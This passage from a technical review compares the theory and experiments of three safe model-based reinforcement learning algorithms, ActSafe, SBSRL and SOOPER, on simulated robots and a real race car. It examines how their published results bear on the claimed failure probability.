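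The warm-up also doesn't provide a safe seed in the theorem's sense, because it trains a model and a policy on the data without anyone checking that the policy is safe. The log-barrier needs a starting policy whose estimated cost is below d, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If the warm-up ends with a policy above the budget, the implementer has to decide how to proceed.

As and colleagues also tried a simulator in place of the warm-up. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a navigation task, then moved to a version with different motor gear and floor damping. They conclude that the agent needs more pessimism when the simulator is less accurate.

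For the race car, Vignola and colleagues collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but slow policy, and trained the networks and critics on them before the first online episode. They write that the resulting prior approximately satisfies their assumptions. In their simulated tasks, the policy that collected the data could be unsafe. They switch off the exploration constraint during offline training, so the agent has no incentive to leave the region the data cover.

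SOOPER's fallback is the closest of the three to the theorem's premise, because it is a concrete policy that the user can test before learning starts.

### The Gaussian-process experiments

The smaller experiments, on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, also depart from the proven algorithms. ActSafe's agent maximises

$$J_n(\pi) - \lambda_{\text{pen}} \max\{\hat P(\pi) - d,\, 0\},$$

where J_n is the exploration reward, λ_pen a large constant, and P̂ the highest cost among a number of randomly simulated trajectories, a quantity that can fall below the true worst case. This makes the constraint soft. With λ_pen = 100, the agent would exceed the budget by 2 if doing so gained more than 200 in exploration reward. For a large enough constant, the best solution does respect the limit whenever some policy can. If no candidate respects it, the optimiser still returns the least bad one, while the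 agent in the theorem would run its safe seed.

The optimiser is iCEM, a sampling method that tries many action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. SBSRL's Gaussian-process experiments also use it, with fixed penalties for the cost and exploration constraints. Vignola and colleagues compared three ways to simulate the sampled models. For their main results they chose the one that draws each transition independently, because it is fast and matches ActSafe's method, but they note that their theory doesn't cover it. They also keep the exploration threshold fixed across episodes, whereas the theorem lowers it as β_n grows.

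The pendulum task of As and colleagues has a cost of max{|ω| − 6, 0}, where ω is the angular velocity, and a budget of d = 0. Gaussian noise gives every policy some chance of |ω| exceeding 6, so no policy can meet this budget. There is therefore no safe seed and, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply, although that chance may be far too small to matter in ten episodes.

The table lists what replaces each premise when the agents use networks.

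| Premise of the theorems | ActSafe | SBSRL | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence set contains f\* | ensemble of latent models | five networks | spread of an ensemble around its mean |
| Cost under the worst plausible model | cost plus λ times disagreement, λ tuned | a constraint for each network | critic trained with a disagreement penalty |
| Failure probability δ | no counterpart | no counterpart | no counterpart |
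| Known cost and reward | predicted from the latent state | learned critics | learned functions |
| Fully observed state | latent state from images | on the car, a window of five steps | measured state, or an embedding of three frames |
| Exact solution of the constrained problem | log-barrier gradient steps | augmented Lagrangian steps | ordinary reinforcement learning, with a switch to the fallback |
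| Safe seed | 200,000 warm-up steps, or a simulator | offline data | policy from a simulator or offline data |

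## What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL on two small simulated machines, a range of simulated robots and one real race car. The agents used Gaussian processes only on the two small machines, so those experiments come closest to the setting of the theorems.

### A pendulum and a cart with a pole

In the smallest tests by As and colleagues, the agent has to swing up a pendulum or a pole mounted on a cart. ActSafe explores for ten episodes without any task reward, then plans the swing-up with the model it has learned. The pendulum must not exceed an angular velocity of 6. At every step the cart is more than 0.5 from the centre of its track, it incurs a cost equal to the excess distance, and these costs may total at most 0.75 per episode.

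ActSafe incurred no cost on either machine. OPAX, which explores without any constraint, did incur costs, and so did a version of ActSafe without pessimism, which plans with the mean model only. The second comparison is more informative, because violations are expected from OPAX, while the other agent differs from ActSafe only in its lack of pessimism. ActSafe's safety came with a lower final reward than either competitor's. On the cart, it used none of its cost budget of 0.75, so it was probably more cautious than the budget required.

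Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two machines, repeating the whole learning process five times with different random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the mean model broke the limit on both machines. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe, whether ActSafe first explored for three episodes or five.

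It is less clear whether this experiment tested a limit on each step or on the expected total over an episode. The paper gives the pendulum's cost as |ω| and its budget as 6. A swing-up turns the pendulum through at least π radians, so with steps of 0.02 seconds the values of |ω| add up to at least 157, which rules out a budget of 6 for the whole episode. The budget makes sense as a limit on each step, as in ActSafe's version of the task, but SBSRL's theorem limits the expected total.

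In the SBSRL paper, Vignola and colleagues tried three ways of generating the sampled models, and two of them produced no violations. The third draws fresh functions from the updated Gaussian process after every episode, and its largest violation on the cart had a mean of 0.0254 and a standard deviation of 0.0568 over five seeds. The standard deviation is √5 times the mean, which for five non-negative numbers happens only if four of them are zero. So one run exceeded the limit by about 0.127, and the other four stayed within it.

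The experiments also varied the exploration threshold. If it was too high, no policy could meet it after a few episodes, so the agent dropped the constraint and then behaved much like one that never explores on purpose. If the threshold was very low, the agent needed more episodes and could end up with less total reward.

### Simulated robots that learn from images

ActSafe's main test used the Safety Gym navigation tasks with camera images, 5 million steps and a budget of 25, as described in the previous section. As and colleagues ran ten seeds and compared ActSafe with three other algorithms. LAMBDA, an earlier method from the same group, also learns a model from images. BSRP-Lag, by Huang and colleagues (2024), is another model-based method for images, and CPO learns without a model. All of them got the same warm-up.

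ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods on every task and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both methods on safety and reward. When the researchers replaced the point-shaped robot with Doggo, a four-legged one, ActSafe again stayed within the budget, but its reward was moderately below LAMBDA's. They left out the box-pushing task for Doggo because all the competitors had failed to solve it.

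A second set of tasks gave no reward until the robot was close to its target. In the button task, for example, the robot earned a reward only within 0.1 of the button. An agent that followed the reward alone learned little, while ActSafe's exploration phase led it to the target. ActSafe's measured cost exceeded the budget once, in the goal-reaching task.

A similar test used a cart-pole task from RWRL, a benchmark suite that adds safety limits and changed dynamics to standard simulated control tasks. The budget was 100 over 1,000 steps. Agents that explored at random or followed the reward alone didn't learn anything useful. An agent with a bonus for uncertainty did learn, but ActSafe performed better.

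The safety constraint seems to have made exploration faster in this task. After a million steps of exploration, ActSafe had learned the dynamics well enough, but OPAX, which explores without the constraint, had not. OPAX recovered an optimal policy with 1.25 million steps. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe finds the rewarding states sooner because it searches a smaller region. This advantage depends on the rewarding states lying inside the safe region.

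The largest robot was a simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles, with a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for each fall. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX and earned about as much reward. However, a ready-made controller handled the walking, so the agent only had to learn where to go.

### Starting from a policy trained elsewhere

SOOPER's agents begin with a fallback policy trained under different conditions. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a race car. They changed the physics between training the fallback and learning online, for instance the length of the pole, the strength of the motors or the friction of the floor. For the race car, only the simulator used for online learning included how the tyres interact with the ground.

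The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard constrained solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which give no safety guarantee during learning. The competitors all started from the same policy. On all five tasks, with five seeds each, SOOPER's largest measured cost stayed within the budget. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every competitor that also stayed within the budget.

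Wendl and colleagues measured the undiscounted cost, whereas SOOPER's theorem bounds the discounted cost. Because costs are non-negative, the undiscounted total is at least as large as the discounted one, so the experiment was stricter than the theorem in this respect.

In a further experiment, the fallback came from 2 million recorded transitions of a navigation task, and SOOPER earned more reward than all the competitors while staying within the budget. In another, the agent controlled a cart-pole from images and came close to the best possible reward without exceeding the budget.

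The quality of the fallback affected how fast the agent learned. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made the goal harder to find. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal both as its fallback and as the starting point for learning. SAILR started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two agents that learned their policies from scratch hadn't solved the task after 200 episodes, even though one of them had SOOPER's fallback. In another test, SOOPER reached the same final performance with each of three fallbacks that differed in how cautious they were.

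Wendl and colleagues also added a uniform random disturbance of up to 0.25 to every action, where actions range from −1 to 1. The fallbacks had been trained without any disturbance. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its reward didn't drop. Wendl and colleagues see this as agreeing with their theorem, since they expect safety for a broad class of noise as long as the fallback is safe. The result is good evidence that the fallbacks had some safety margin, but the theorem as stated covers only Gaussian noise added to the next state.

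SBSRL's simulated experiments have the most runs. Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models and policies on the same offline data and ran five online seeds from each, for 25 runs per task. The five tasks were navigation to a goal, a race car, a humanoid, a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. The competitors were SOOPER and MBPO, the model-based algorithm that the SBSRL and SOOPER implementations build on. SBSRL stayed within the budget in all episodes and earned more reward than the safe competitors. MBPO, which has no pessimism, exceeded the budget on some tasks. The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't list final rewards or costs.

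### The race car

The hardware evidence comes from the remote-controlled car used as an example throughout. In SOOPER's experiment, the car had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The cost was the car's kinetic energy whenever it touched a tyre, plus 1 for every step outside the arena. Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback in a simulator, then let the car learn in the real arena, with five seeds. The measured cost stayed within the budget, and the final reward was about twice the fallback's.

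The reward consists of progress towards the goal, a bonus of 1 for every step spent within 0.3 of it, and small penalties for large or abrupt commands. The progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so their total is about the same for every run that ends at the goal. Doubling the reward therefore mostly means that the car reached the goal more often or sooner.

They repeated the experiment, again with five seeds, using a fallback trained on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of data. The car had collected this data while running the policy from the simulator. SOOPER again improved on its fallback and stayed within the budget.

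Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same setup for 75 episodes with three seeds and a cost budget of 15. It improved on the policy learned from offline data and kept its cost below the budget. A version that started from the same five networks but enforced the constraint only on the mean of their cost estimates had higher costs during training.

ActSafe has only been tested in simulation in the paper that introduced it.

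### What pessimism buys and what it costs

The best evidence for the central idea of these methods comes from experiments that removed only pessimism. Without it, the agent was less safe on the pendulum, the cart-pole and the real car. In SBSRL's simulated benchmarks, the mean-only version earned about as much reward as the full algorithm but didn't reliably stay within the budget.

In SOOPER, the weight on the uncertainty penalty can be raised gradually. On the cart-pole, a larger weight kept the cost within the budget more consistently but reduced the reward, a loss that Wendl and colleagues describe as minor.

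The pessimism penalty mattered most in ActSafe's test with changed dynamics, in which the agent moved from a simulator to a version of the task with different physics. As and colleagues ran five seeds with and without pessimism, and with and without the log-barrier optimiser. Without these two components, the agent did not always stay safe after the move. With pessimism, it sometimes earned less reward. Replacing the log-barrier with an augmented Lagrangian earned slightly more reward but exceeded the budget.

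The loss of reward ranges from almost nothing in SBSRL's benchmarks to a visible gap on ActSafe's small machines. This may reflect the tasks more than the algorithms. An uncertain agent has to leave a margin below the limit, so pessimism reduces reward only slightly if the best policy stays well away from the limit, and more if the best policy uses most of the budget.

SOOPER's exploration bonus shows a similar trade-off. On the cart-pole, the average reward lost per episode was smallest when the bonus had a medium weight. With a lower weight the agent didn't expand its safe region enough, and with a higher one it spent too long exploring. The weight mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

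These comparisons show that pessimism reduces violations. They don't show how often violations still occur, which is what δ limits.

### How the papers count violations

A direct test of the theorems would count the runs in which some policy's expected cost exceeded d. The published figures mostly show averages over runs instead.

ActSafe's main test plots the mean cost of ten seeds. If nine runs have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 60, the mean is 24, which is below the budget of 25 even though one run in ten is unsafe. The standard error is 4, so the shaded band around the curve would cross the budget and warn a careful reader. For most other experiments, As and colleagues report the median of five seeds, which stays below the budget even if two runs exceed it.

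Vignola and colleagues plot the mean of their 25 runs with a 95% percentile band. This band can leave out an unsafe run. If 24 runs had a cost of 10 and one had a cost of 40, the usual percentile interpolation would put the top of the band at 22. But they also state that SBSRL met the constraint in all 25 runs, which is more useful than the band.

The experiments estimate a policy's expected cost by averaging over episodes. As and colleagues average over 50 episodes after each round of training, and Wendl and colleagues use 128. The 90/10 policy from the first section is safe, although its bad episodes cost 200. Its average over 50 episodes exceeds the limit of 25 in 23% of cases. If the share of bad episodes rises to 15%, the expected cost is 30 and the policy is unsafe, but the average is still 25 or less in 36% of cases with 50 episodes and in about a quarter with 128.

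The single violation in the sparse-reward tasks could therefore be a false alarm, and an unsafe policy could also have gone unnoticed. Over repeated checks, a policy close to the limit with a highly variable cost would eventually produce a measurement above it. SOOPER's largest measurement in all of training was below the limit, so its costs were probably well below it or varied little.

On the real car, SBSRL runs each policy for one episode. The plotted cost of an episode is therefore the average of three single episodes, one per seed, each with a different policy. This average can be below the budget of 15 even when one episode is far above it. For example, costs of 0, 0 and 40 have a mean of 13.3. A single high cost doesn't prove that a policy was unsafe either, because the budget applies to the average over many episodes. A policy that costs 100 in one episode out of five has an expected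 cost of 20 and is unsafe. If the agent used such a policy for three episodes before improving it, the chance of seeing no collision would be 51%. Over all 75 episodes, that chance would be practically zero, so the experiment would have exposed a lasting problem but could easily have missed a brief one.

The violation counts also exclude ActSafe's warm-up and the episodes that produced the offline data for SBSRL's simulated tasks. All of the clean records above therefore cover only agents that already had a usable model or a safe policy.

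### How many clean runs a small δ needs

Suppose that a fraction p of all runs contains an unsafe policy. The chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. If this chance is below 5%, then N clean runs exclude that value of p with 95% confidence, so the largest failure rate still compatible with the data is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}\quad\text{for large } N .$$

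For N = 5 the exact figure is 45%, so five clean runs are compatible with an algorithm that fails in 40% of runs. The table assumes that every run was clean in the theorem's sense, which can't be fully confirmed from the averages above.

| Runs per task | Where | Largest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | SBSRL on the race car | 63% |
| 5 | SOOPER on the race car and on each simulated task; Gaussian-process tests | 45% |
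| 10 | ActSafe in Safety Gym | 26% |
| 25 | SBSRL on each simulated task | 11% |
| 59 | needed to exclude 5% | 5% |
| 299 | needed to exclude 1% | 1% |

The 11% limit for SBSRL is too low if failures come from bad starting models. The 25 runs share five starting models, all trained on the same data set. If a run's safety depends on its starting model, each task has only five independent trials, and the limit is 45% again. If it depends on a gap in the shared data set, each task has only one independent trial.

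Counting episodes instead of runs doesn't solve the problem. Three runs of 75 episodes on the race car contain 225 policies, but the policies within a run depend on the same data, and δ refers to whole runs. Combining tasks helps a little more. SOOPER's five tasks with five seeds each give 25 clean runs, which limit the average failure rate across the tasks to 11%, though one task could still have a much higher rate.

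The samples are also too small to rank the three methods in the sampling comparison on the cart. One method failed in one of five runs, and the other two never failed. If all three had the same failure rate of 7%, the chance of exactly one failure in 15 runs would be 38%.

Tuned settings, such as ActSafe's penalty weight and SBSRL's exploration threshold, weaken the evidence further. If researchers try several values on a task and keep one that gives clean runs, clean final runs on that task are weaker evidence about a new task, where nobody has tried any values.

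In the experiments, an agent that follows the structure of the theorem, with networks in place of the confidence set, stayed within its budget in a varied set of tasks where agents without pessimism often didn't. This result is useful, but it is narrower than the claim by Wendl and colleagues that their experiments "validate our theoretical guarantees in practice". The theorem follows from its assumptions, so an experiment can only test whether those assumptions hold on a particular machine. SOOPER's network version also has no δ to compare with an observed failure rate.

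A much stronger test would take little compute in simulation. Vignola and colleagues report that each of their simulated experiments takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics card, so 59 runs of one task would take less than four days. The evaluator could also run every policy thousands of times to measure its expected cost accurately. With a Gaussian process, they could count how often the true dynamics fall outside the confidence set across episodes, which would show whether a rule of thumb such as β = 2 is good enough for the task.

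The same test on the real car would take 59 × 75 = 4,425 episodes, each with a reset. At a minute per episode, that is about 74 hours of supervised driving, and it would rule out only a failure rate above 5% for one car in one arena.

### Who made the comparisons

Yarden As and Andreas Krause co-wrote all three papers, and in each one the paper's own algorithm does best overall. SOOPER beat its competitors in the paper by Wendl and colleagues, and SBSRL then beat SOOPER in the paper by Vignola and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Vignola and colleagues used different starting policies. They took SOOPER's fallback and critics from the offline run that also initialised SBSRL. This gave both methods the same information, but SOOPER's designers might have trained a different fallback.

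CRPO and the primal-dual method do not guarantee safety during training, so their violations there are weak evidence of how hard violations are to avoid. Comparisons with SAILR, and between SBSRL and SOOPER, are more informative because all three methods are meant to be safe while they learn.

The hardware experiments have even more in common, because SBSRL's follow SOOPER's setup. All 13 hardware runs with pessimism, ten for SOOPER and three for SBSRL, used one type of car on one task. They don't show how either method would perform on a machine that wears out, changes its load or works near people. Vignola and colleagues have published code for both versions of SBSRL, and As and colleagues have published code for their image-based experiments, so other groups can repeat the simulated experiments with more seeds.
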